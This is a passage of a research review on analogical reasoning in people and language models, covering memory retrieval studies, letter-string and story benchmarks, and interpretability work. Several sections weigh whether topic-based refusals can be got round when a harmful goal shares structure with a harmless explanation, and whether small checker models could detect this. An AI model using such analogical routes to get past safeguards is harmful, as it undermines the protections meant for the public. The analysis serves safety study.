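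Gentner and colleagues tested the model on nine of their story sets, with 36 stories in its memory and the originals as prompts. Of the nine stories of each type, it retrieved seven that were literally similar, four surface matches, one analogy and none that shared only events. People show the same order. The test was modest because researchers had to encode every story by hand, and the model always retrieves something, which is unrealistic.

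Gentner and colleagues suggest that surface features are usually a good guide for recall, because an animal that looks like a tiger generally is one. They add that people remember so much that they might be reminded of too many cases to manage if every shared relation could trigger a memory. Beginners also often misjudge which relations matter in a subject, so it may be safer for them to store and find cases by features that won't change as they learn.

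Topic-based refusal sorts requests roughly as the first stage of MAC/FAC sorts memories. If MAC/FAC is about right, a person planning a siege is most likely to be reminded of what they have read about castles, armies and walls, which a rule against discussing fortresses would cover. The rule would allow the explanation of tumour treatment, which the person is least likely to think of. This is an inference from memory experiments, but it suggests that refusing by topic works better against ordinary readers than one would expect of a method that ignores causal structure.

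### Is the bias as strong outside the laboratory?

Holyoak and Koh had already found conditions in which people readily retrieve an analogy. They recruited psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students read in the laboratory about an expensive lightbulb with a snapped filament. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass, while a weak laser would do neither. Without any hint, 81% proposed aiming several weak lasers at the filament from different directions, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks.

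A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. To test how much this similarity helped, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the lightbulb story, gave each to a different group, and then set the tumour problem. They varied the surface of the story by having the repair use either lasers or ultrasound. They varied its structure by changing the difficulty: either a strong beam would break the glass, as in the tumour problem, or no single machine was strong enough. The table gives the percentage who found the converging rays before the hint and the total after it.

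| Difficulty | Laser | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong beam breaks the glass | 69%, then 75% | 38%, then 81% |
| No machine is strong enough | 33%, then 60% | 13%, then 47% |

Before the hint, surface similarity and structural similarity made about the same difference. After the hint, surface similarity no longer mattered, but people who had read about weak machines still did worse.

Holyoak and Koh agree with Gentner and colleagues that surface features matter more for finding an analogy than for using it, but disagree about whether structure helps people find one. Gentner and colleagues reply that a problem-solving task measures several steps at once. Someone who thinks of the lightbulb, sees no use for it and moves on gets the same result as someone who never thought of it, so the task understates superficial remindings. Swapping a laser for ultrasound is also a small change between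 two stories about mending a lightbulb in a physics laboratory, so equal effects here don't imply that surface and structure matter equally in general. Holyoak and Koh suspect that most people need at least one pair of closely similar elements, such as X-rays and lasers, to be reminded at all.

Shared structure probably affects recall even without such a pair. In three experiments using stories with little or no surface similarity, Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) found that shared structure still influenced which stories people recalled.

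Another criticism is that memory tasks, such as memorising paragraphs about hawks, are unlike the situations in which people normally use analogies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) asked people for analogies to support an argument, and they produced many more than people do in memory tasks. On this view, people look past surface similarities when they have a purpose, and laboratory tasks made them seem worse at analogy than they are.

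Trench and Minervino (2015) objected that these people might have made up their analogies on the spot. Someone can invent a story about a household to make a point about a national budget without remembering any particular household. To test retrieval, they needed memories that they could identify but hadn't planted, so they used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a situation with the same structure as one in a film and had to come up with a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't.

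Surface similarity clearly matters outside the memory laboratory too. But the encyclopedia's conclusion that spontaneous transfer is rare without it seems a little strong, because 30% of people with an argument to win found a distant case. Someone trying to achieve something harmful also has a purpose, and may resemble these participants more than the students who read about Karla. However, most chatbot explanations are shorter and less memorable than a two-hour film.

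### What makes distant cases easier to find

People vary widely around these averages. Gentner and colleagues describe a study in which Laura Novick (1988) gave mathematics problems to expert and novice students. The experts were more likely to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. Like the novices, they were often reminded of problems that only looked similar, but they rejected these faster. Expert physicists also often come up with structural analogies when working on hard problems.

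MAC/FAC offers an explanation that doesn't require experts to have a different kind of memory. An expert describes many situations with the same small set of abstract concepts, which count in the content vector like any others. Suppose the person in the numerical example has learned the concept of collateral damage and uses it once each in describing the tumour problem and the fortress. The fortress story's score rises from 10 to 11. The story of the two doctors still scores 12 and the threshold is still 10.8, so the fortress story now reaches the second stage and can be selected there.

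Having a name for a relation may therefore help people find other examples of it. The encyclopedia suggests that experts build schemas for their field partly by learning its technical terms, and cites research by Jamrozik and Gentner on labels for relations. In 2020 they published *Relational labeling unlocks inert knowledge*. Inert knowledge is what people have learned but fail to recall when it would be useful.

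Comparing examples also helps, and Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call it the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Catrambone and Holyoak gave some students two stories with converging solutions, one about the general and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. Without a hint, 47% of those who had to write down how the stories were alike solved the tumour problem, compared with 16% of those who only summarised each story. With the hint, the two groups did about equally well, at 68% and 74%. Writing the comparison had helped people notice the analogy but had not made them better at applying it.

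Comparing the two stories probably helps because it draws attention to what they share, which can then become a general schema without specific details such as soldiers or buckets. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found a similar benefit among novice negotiators, who gained much more from comparing two cases than from studying them separately.

Comparing two stories did not help Catrambone and Holyoak's participants after a delay of half an hour and another task. To transfer the solution without a hint a week later, participants needed much more support: three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed attention to the solution, and a tumour problem slightly reworded to emphasise what it had in common with the stories. People who read an explanation once get much less support than this.

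A teacher who wants students to understand convergence will name the principle, give several examples from different fields and ask what they have in common. A helpful language model may well explain it the same way. If the research on memory applies, this kind of explanation is the most useful to an honest student, but it is also the one a reader is most likely to recall when later working out how to attack a fortress. Readers would be less likely to recall a short answer about rays alone, but that answer would also be less useful to the medical student who asked.

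## Can language models follow shared relations when surface features point elsewhere?

Mapping is easiest to test when the prompt contains both situations, because the model then has nothing to retrieve. Researchers can make surface features misleading by moving a familiar problem into unfamiliar material or by adding a wrong answer that looks like the right one. A model that still answers correctly has presumably followed the shared relations.

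### The argument over alphabets

Much of this research uses letter strings. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see that the last letter moved one place along the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, several kinds of text-based analogy problems, including letter strings and grids of numbers. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of them, although nobody had trained it to solve analogies. The paper called this ability emergent, meaning that it was a by-product of learning to predict text.

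GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text in which the alphabet runs in its usual order, so it might have been completing familiar patterns. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) offers a general way to check for this using counterfactual tasks, which require the same reasoning as an ordinary task but change its usual conditions. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that depends on familiar cases should do worse on the altered version.

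In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) applied this idea to letter strings. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. Across all the versions, people gave the expected answer 75% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did worse with shuffled letters and worse still with symbols.

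Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were failing at counting. To see what changed in a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It did about as well as people, and it used the programs only to look up the positions of letters. When they told it not to run code, it solved 22.5% of the problems, about the same as ordinary GPT-4.

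Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. GPT-4 could name the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time. But finding a letter's neighbour is easier than measuring the gap between two letters, and an analogy can require both. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they objected that letter strings were meant to isolate general analogical reasoning, and that counting positions went against that purpose.

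The experiment with code settles the narrow question in favour of Webb and colleagues, since GPT-4 could evidently find and apply the rule once a program supplied the positions. It gives less support to the idea that GPT-4 reasoned as people do, because people needed no program. That difference matters more to psychologists than to anyone worried about refusals, because a chatbot's user benefits from whatever tools the chatbot has.

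### Letter strings since then

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. All groups attempted the same kinds of puzzle in three alphabets: the familiar Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet to test near transfer, and an invented list of keyboard symbols to test far transfer. The table shows how often each group gave the expected answer.

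| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet but worse than them with symbols. Part of the problem was again order. All the models could repeat a symbol, which requires no knowledge of the list, but they struggled to move back one place or forward two. Trouble with order doesn't fully explain the results, though. When Stevenson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 directly for a symbol's neighbours, it did about as well as it had with letters, but its analogies were still much worse with symbols.

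The models also sometimes copied the example too literally. If a b changes to a c, then g h should change to g i, but a solver who copies the letter c will answer g c. Between 5% and 21% of the models' answers had this error, and practically none of the people's did.

These models could write out almost no reasoning, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Many newer models can reason at length in writing before they answer. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) reports results for five recent models on the shuffled alphabet from the earlier dispute. Each model had to infer one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting the string. The relevant step was one place in the alphabet in half of the 1,200 problems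 and two places in the other half. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected string.

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models scored higher on the two-place problems than the people in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, who scored 51.5%. That is a rather low standard, since those participants were doing a short online task for three dollars. There are also large gaps behind the averages. When the step was two places, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the sequences that contained a wrong letter.

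The weakness that started the argument has nearly disappeared in GPT-5.4, which scored 89.3% on the one-place problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 99.2% at its highest. Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet that had already appeared in published research, so the models may have seen it in training. But a model that was simply recalling answers would probably not have gained so much from extra reasoning.

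### Stories with the same moral

Letter strings have so little content that they are convenient for testing but a poor stand-in for an explanation of how something works. Stories are closer. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tests models on short stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs. Given one story, the model has to choose which of two others is analogous to it. The two illustrate different proverbs, and the right answer is the one whose proverb matches the first story's.

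In one of the stories, Emily trains with her mentor, Kim, and finishes a marathon. A story about another runner might share the characters, setting and action but have a different moral, while a story about learning the violin could have the same moral and nothing else in common. Sourati and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately, so the right answer, the wrong answer, both or neither could resemble the original on the surface. Guessing would give 50% in every row of the table.

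| Right answer looks | Wrong answer looks | Text-similarity program | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Similar | Similar | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Different | Different | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| Different | Similar | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 did nearly as well as people when the right answer looked similar. In the last row, where surface features matched the wrong story, its score fell far below chance, so those features were misleading it. People's scores dropped by only a few points, although the human figures come from just two research assistants, who each judged 120 examples.

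The similarity program compares texts by their overall meaning. It is a useful baseline, but its 1% score exaggerates the contrast because Sourati and colleagues used the same program to pick the least similar story with the right proverb. A high score in the last row doesn't prove that a model reasons by analogy, because it could get one by always choosing the story that looks less like the original. UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model, scored 74.6% in that row but only 60.7% in the easiest one.

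*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026) turned these stories into a harder test. A model sees one story and 20 candidates in random order, and scores each candidate from 0 to 10 for how analogous it is to the story. The candidates include both analogies and non-analogies, and some of each look similar to the story while others look different.

The main measure is mean average precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of the 20 candidates are analogous and the model ranks them first, third and sixth. At first place, one out of one candidate so far is right. At third place it is two out of three, and at sixth place three out of six. The average precision for this story is

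(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

The final score is the mean over all the starting stories, and a perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.818 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.816. Two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored about 0.35 each.

A second measure, pairwise accuracy, is easier to interpret. It is how often the model ranks an analogous story above one that isn't analogous. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did this about 89% of the time. The small Llama models did it 49% and 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

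McGovern and colleagues don't give separate results for the pairs in which surface features point to the wrong story, but we can estimate a rough lower bound. If the four kinds of pair were equally common and GPT-5.2 got every pair of the other three kinds right, it would need to get 57% of the hardest kind right to average 89%. That would be about twice GPT-4's score in the earlier test. The true mix of pairs may have been different, but a large improvement since GPT-4 seems likely.

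Stories that share a proverb are also more loosely related than the fortress and the tumour. Two stories can both illustrate "no pain, no gain" without their events corresponding one by one. A model that can identify each story's moral could match them without working out which characters correspond.

### Melting ice on a grid

The two leading models had almost the same scores on stories but very different scores on *ARCANA*, a test from October 2026. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) wrote its 200 puzzles, which represent real things, such as candles on a cake, pulleys and cats, as coloured squares on a grid. The solver sees three to five examples of a grid before and after a change, then has to draw the result for a new grid.

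In one puzzle, teal squares represent ice, red squares hot water and blue squares cold water, but solvers aren't told this. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many squares as the ice and hot water did together. Thinking of water gives a solver most of the rule, which they would otherwise have to work out from the coloured squares in the examples.

| | Exact answers only | Small slips allowed |
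|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The comparison favors the models because a model got credit for a puzzle if any of its 12 attempts succeeded, while each person had one attempt. Most of the puzzles were fair, since at least two people gave exactly the right answer for 93.5% of them. However, the participants were undergraduates who had up to five days and earned a bonus for each correct answer. One of the researchers marked all the answers by hand, which matters mainly for the column that counts answers with slips as correct.

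Claude Opus 4.5 ranked stories well, so its ARCANA result is hard to explain as a general inability to map relations. ARCANA also requires a model to read one grid accurately and draw another without mistakes. Chen and colleagues left each model on its default reasoning setting, which may have favoured some models over others.

ARCANA also tests more than mapping, because the model has to think of ice or pulleys for itself. This seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro always named a suitable real-world comparison and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never named one and got none right. Chen and colleagues also built a system that proposes several comparisons and tests each one by writing a program. It solved nine of 17 puzzles they had chosen mostly for their difficulty. If models often fail because they don't think of the right comparison,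 ARCANA probably understates how well they can use one they are given.

### What happens inside a model

Scores can't show how a model reached its answer. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of three open models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, as they complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". The answer is George Orwell, and the relation is "author of".

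Lee and colleagues first removed questions where the model didn't know who wrote the two books, because failing those wouldn't show whether it could use analogy. They also removed questions where it produced "George Orwell" after seeing only "1984 is to", because it could have relied on an association between the book and its author. From the remaining questions, they took 500 that each model got right and 500 that it got wrong.

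A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates, based on the preceding words, a list of numbers for every word called its internal representation. Lee and colleagues blocked the last word of the prompt from drawing on particular earlier words. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. So by those layers, the information the model needed from the first pair was mostly stored at "Jane Austen".

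To find out what the representation contained, they copied it into a different prompt that led the model to describe it in words. The descriptions included facts about Jane Austen whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but they included the relation "author of" much more often when it had. This suggests that the model represents the relation separately from facts about the two things it connects, and that it needs the relation to solve the analogy.

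Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the failures in two steps, which separate encoding a relation from applying it:

1. **Encoding.** They replaced the first pair in the prompt with another pair that had the same relation and had worked in a different question. For example, they might swap Persuasion and Jane Austen for another book and its author. This corrected 32% to 38% of the failures, depending on the model, with a maximum of 38.4% for Gemma-7B. In these cases, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair.
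2. **Applying.** Where the new pair didn't help, they copied the internal representation of the pair's second item (the author, in this example) onto the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. This corrected another 26% to 38% of the remaining failures. Here the model had apparently extracted the relation but had not carried it across to the second half.

Together, the two repairs corrected between 50% and 62% of the failures. The second figure is a little high because Lee and colleagues reported the best-performing combination of layers and tested only three relations. The result is still informative. They contrast it with research on people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

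They also studied stories, using chat versions of similar models. Each model had to choose between an analogous story and one that shared more nouns with the original. For each choice, Lee and colleagues compared the internal representations of the words in the two stories and counted the mutual best matches, in which each word was the other's closest counterpart. They divided this count by the number of words in the shorter text:

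alignment score = mutual best matches / length of the shorter text

In one pair of stories, the tokens for "water" matched those for "air", and the tokens for "house" matched those for "lungs". The analogous story had the higher alignment score when the models chose correctly, while the story with the shared nouns had the higher score in most layers when they chose wrongly. This looks much like the one-to-one matching in Gentner's theory, but the correlation doesn't prove that the alignment produced the choice.

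Researchers can do this only with models whose internal numbers are public, and these three may be a poor guide to the strongest models. They have only 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on the symbol puzzles of Stevenson and colleagues. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also ranked stories far better than the two small Llama models, although size alone may not explain that gap, since the larger Llama did no better than the smaller one. The task also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can write down that Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion* before working out who wrote *1984*. Having the relation in the text might avoid much of the difficulty in applying it. Nobody has shown this for the leading models, but it would fit GPT-5.4's improvement with more reasoning.

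### Mapping or learned association?

These results could mean that models represent relations and match the things that play the same role. They could also mean that models have learned so many associations from text that they can often produce the right answer without this matching. Most test scores fit both explanations. For example, a model may rank a story highly because its events correspond to those of another story, or because its training text included thousands of stories in which hard work leads to success.

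The best tests use correspondences that a model can't have learned in advance. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, paired ordinary words with arbitrary strings of characters. In one puzzle, "torso" goes with V, "shirt" with V # V, and "head" with M. "Hat" should then go with M # M, because a hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso. Someone who looked only at the characters would guess this about one time in four. Claude 3 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time, about as often as people did, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B gave it only about 35% of the time.

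Association alone does not easily explain Claude 3's result. No text would have taught it that hats go with M # M, so it must have used the relation between clothes and parts of the body. Lee and colleagues' analogies are also good evidence for the first reading, because the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer by association with the last item. Their repairs then changed the answers by changing how the model handled the relation.

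The evidence for the second reading comes mainly from the errors. GPT-4 usually chose the lookalike story when the other option had an unfamiliar surface. Musker and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the meaningful words in simpler puzzles with unrelated ones such as "banana" and "fireplace". The characters alone still formed an obvious pattern, which GPT-4 and Claude 3 could usually complete when there were no words. With the unrelated words, their scores fell by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with the original puzzles. People's scores fell by about 15 points, though only 14 people took these versions. Changing the order of a puzzle's lines also lowered the models' scores but did not affect people's.

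The two readings are compatible, and the older models probably did some of each. They could use a relation when the task made it prominent, but irrelevant features easily distracted them. The newest results suggest that this distraction is much weaker in the best models. They don't show that it has disappeared, because most tests of recent models don't include cases where surface features conflict with the right relations and report those results separately. Repeating the four-way story test with current models would take little work and would answer much of the question. A stricter version could use Gentner's two stories about Zerdia, which have the same characters and opening events but different causes and endings, and ask the model what corresponds to what.

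For refusals, it seems safer to assume that a leading model can map a harmless explanation onto a harmful target when both are in its prompt, since newer models have largely stopped missing such connections. Small models still often miss them, which could also be a safety problem if a developer uses one to check for shared structure. The results on stories suggest that a model like the 8-billion-parameter Llama would do no better than chance at judging whether an explanation of tumour treatment has the same structure as a plan for taking a fortress.

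## Do language models notice a useful analogy without being told to look?

Most tests of mapping include a more or less open cue that there is an analogy to find. Ordinary conversations lack this cue, so if a user asked about tumours and then, an hour later, about fortresses, the model would have to notice unprompted that its earlier answer bears on the new question. People are poor at this. Gick and Holyoak found that most of their participants ignored the fortress story until somebody hinted at it.

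Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, ran a similar experiment on business students and eight language models. Their earlier preprint, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), compares the same students with only GPT-4 and gives fuller counts.

### Two stories and two problems

Everyone first read two stories. The radiation story is Duncker's tumour problem with its solution, converging beams, so the tumour problem is now the base. In the dolphin story, dolphins nudge shipwrecked sailors in every direction, but only those who drift towards land come home, and they say the dolphins nudged them to safety. The story illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

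Each participant then received one of two business problems. In the factory problem, a coastal factory needs a steady flow of supplies, but shipping has become too expensive and neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything. The intended solution is to split the supplies between routes that converge on the factory. In the HR problem, a voluntary training course raised productivity by 23% among the employees who completed it. The company then made the course compulsory, and productivity fell by 8%. The intended explanation is that people who found the course useless had dropped out while it was voluntary, so the 23% gain was measured only among those it suited.

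The radiation story fits the factory problem and the dolphin story fits the HR problem. Each participant also had a story that didn't fit, so the experiment could measure false matches as well as missed ones.

The 199 students attended a business school in France. Each model attempted each problem 16 times with a hint and 16 times without, starting fresh each time, for a total of 512 responses. The hint was that one of the stories could help, but it didn't identify which one. Puranam and colleagues also recorded which stories each respondent claimed to have used.

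### Precision and recall

A confusion matrix sorts these claims by whether the story really fitted the problem. The preprint gives this one for GPT-4 and the radiation story, with a hint:

| | Credited the radiation story | Did not credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory problem (story fits) | 15 | 0 |
| HR problem (story doesn't fit) | 14 | 1 |

Recall is how often the respondent credited the story when it fit, and precision is how often the story fit when the respondent credited it.

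recall = 15 / (15 + 0) = 1.00

precision = 15 / (15 + 14) ≈ 0.52

GPT-4 had perfect recall in the 30 hinted trials, but it credited the dolphin story in all 30 and the radiation story in 29. A program that always credited both stories, without reading either, would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, and GPT-4 did better than that in only one trial. The hint got GPT-4 to mention the stories, but these results are almost no evidence that it could tell which one was relevant.

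| With a hint | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, radiation story | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| People, radiation story | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| People, dolphin story | 0.75 | 0.39 |

People made the opposite mistake of usually crediting no story, but when they did credit one, it was more often the right one.

Without a hint, GPT-4 credited neither story in any trial. Puranam and colleagues record this as zero precision, which makes the result look worse than it was. Precision is the share of credits that went to the right story, and GPT-4 gave no credits, so its precision is undefined (0/0). Of the 107 people without a hint, 16 credited the right story and four credited the wrong one.

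### The other models

Most of the other models in the journal version showed much the same pattern. Without a hint, recall was near zero for all of them except Gemma 3 27B, which credited the right story every time. With a hint, recall reached 100% for every model except Mistral 7B, which stayed at zero. Puranam and colleagues suggest that this is partly a demand effect, meaning that models treat the mention of an analogy as an instruction to produce one.

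Three of the models, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Once they had the hint, they were more selective than the other models, with precision as high as 90%. They also solved 60% to 100% of the problems. Most of the other models solved only 10% to 50% of the factory problems, even with a hint.

In the preprint, GPT-4 went from solving the factory problem once in 15 trials to solving it every time. The students' success rate rose only from 6% to 9%. Twelve of the 46 students who had the hint credited the radiation story, but only four solved the problem, so most of those who picked the right story still failed to solve it.

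### How the false matches went wrong

Some of the false matches were based on surface features. GPT-4 used the dolphin story to suggest carrying the factory's goods with underwater drones. Other answers to the HR problem linked targeted beams to targeted training programmes, which have little in common beyond the word "targeted".

Reasoning models more often invented false causal parallels, which made up 50% to 100% of their errors, depending on the model and the problem. One recurring error was to reason that because a doctor splits one strong beam into several weaker ones, a company should replace its single training course with a different one for each department. This argument is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the pilot looked so successful.

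The underwater drones are easy to dismiss, but the argument about departments could go unchallenged in a meeting. If this carries over to harmful targets, a person who asks a model for analogies would get plausible wrong ones mixed in with the right ones, and would need to know the target well to tell them apart. The model would then be less useful to a novice than to an expert. This is an inference, since Puranam and colleagues did not test whether people could spot the errors.

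The coding may also understate the models' performance. The preprint gives one GPT-4 answer to the HR problem as an example of a surface error because it draws on the radiation story. But the same answer includes the point that employees who expected no benefit could leave the voluntary pilot, which is most of the intended explanation.

### What the experiment can and can't tell us

Both stories were in the prompt, so the experiment tests noticing and not retrieval, and the models had only two candidates to consider.

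A more serious problem is that crediting a story is different from using it. Without a hint, GPT-4 solved the HR problem in 14 of 15 trials but credited neither story. With the hint, it solved only one more, but it credited the dolphin story in all 15 trials and the radiation story in 14. GPT-4 probably already knew about survivorship bias, since the idea is common in writing about business and statistics. It may also have used the dolphin story in the trials without a hint and not mentioned it. Control trials with no stories would help to separate these explanations.

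The factory result is harder to explain away because the solutions themselves changed. Even so, a hint might help just by making a model try harder. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) controls for this in a different kind of task, where a model has to apply a constraint it already knows. Six models received increasingly strong hints, as well as control hints that drew attention to something else. Accuracy rose steadily with the real hints and stayed flat with the controls. So hints can work by bringing up the relevant knowledge, and this probably also happened with the factory.

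The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-5 judged whether each solution contained the intended causal steps, and its verdicts matched earlier human coding for 82% of people's solutions and up to 93% of models' solutions. One published result also looks wrong. Puranam and colleagues report an accuracy of 80% to 100% for Mistral 7B, counting both the fitting stories it credited and the unfitting ones it left out. But its recall was zero, so it missed all the fitting stories, which should make up half of all cases. Its accuracy should therefore be at most 50%, unless the journal version counted cases differently from the preprint.

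The models are also old by now. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest of the eight from 2025. Precision improved among the reasoning models, which suggests that current models would make fewer false matches, but this gives little evidence about whether they would notice the right story unaided.

### Worked examples from another field

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt before the real question. If the examples come from another field, the model has to work out what they have in common with the question. Nobody tells the model that the examples are relevant, but their position in the prompt strongly implies that they are.

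*Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) reports that models given no examples often fail to reuse reasoning patterns that mathematical and logical problems share. The models skip a step in a chain of reasoning, follow only one of two branches, or miss a condition that blocks a conclusion. Including a single solved problem from the other field in the prompt can correct these errors.

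Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, measured the effect across six sets of logic and mathematics problems. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 27B, whose score on a set of deduction puzzles rose from 77.7% to 90.0% when it first saw solved problems from a different logic test. Smaller models often did worse with examples than without. Gemma 3 4B fell from 56.4% to 36.7% on the same puzzles when a search program picked the examples by the words they shared with the question, but it gained two points when the program picked them by overall meaning. Gemma 3 27B gained about six points even from examples picked by shared words.

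Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to examples with the same chain of reasoning as the question. They may be right, but an example can also help by showing how to set out an answer. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) used a method called analogical prompting, which has models write their own examples by telling them to recall related problems before solving the given one. *Relevant or Random* (2024) told models to write random examples instead, and these helped about as much. Random examples about biology raised scores on school mathematics problems by 4%. The correctness of the examples mattered most. An improvement after seeing examples is therefore weak evidence of analogy unless the researchers also test irrelevant ones.

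The problems in these tests are also fairly similar. A logic puzzle about imaginary creatures and one about the order of books on a shelf are worded differently, but both are obviously logic puzzles. A problem about a fortress and one about a tumour are much less obviously alike.

### Asking for distant ideas

Research on creativity uses more distant pairs. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products. Half the ideas had to draw on a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack, and the other half had to meet a user need.

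A random source made people's ideas more original, raising the average rating from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. The models' ideas were more original than people's without a source, and adding one did not improve them on average. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did benefit, but only from the more distant half of the sources. Liu, Dubova and colleagues suggest that the models could already reach moderately distant ideas without help.

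People mostly borrowed the look of the source. Given a cactus, for example, they proposed a thorny backpack to deter thieves. The models more often borrowed how the source worked, proposing a backpack that collects water from the air as a cactus does. One researcher rated all 1,400 ideas by hand, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the examples make a difference easy to believe. This result is almost the reverse of what happened in the business problems, where GPT-4 made surface errors. But the creativity task differed importantly in having no false matches to make, because a backpack design can borrow something from nearly any source.

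In scientific work, an analogy can fail, and the model usually has to find one without a source in the prompt. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, compared three ways of asking a model for solutions to 50 biomedical research problems. They asked for a solution, asked for a solution from another field, or had the model build an explicit analogy first. To build the analogy, the model listed the objects and relations in the problem, found another field with matching relations, and searched that field for a method. The table shows the share of solutions that a language model judged novel after checking them against published research.

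| | Plain request | Another field | Explicit analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Language models mostly answered plain requests with well-known methods. Even when Shen and colleagues asked for solutions from other fields, 150 answers to a problem drew on only seven or eight different fields on average. With explicit analogies, the answers drew on about three and a half times as many.

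One of the resulting analogies came from chess. Chess programs often give a piece a value that depends on its square, and blend one set of values for the opening with another for the endgame. The model applied this method to predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material used as drugs, where the effect of a pattern depends on how close it is to the end of the strand. The chess method beat a comparable simple model on five of six datasets when the researchers split the data at random, and on all six with a different split.

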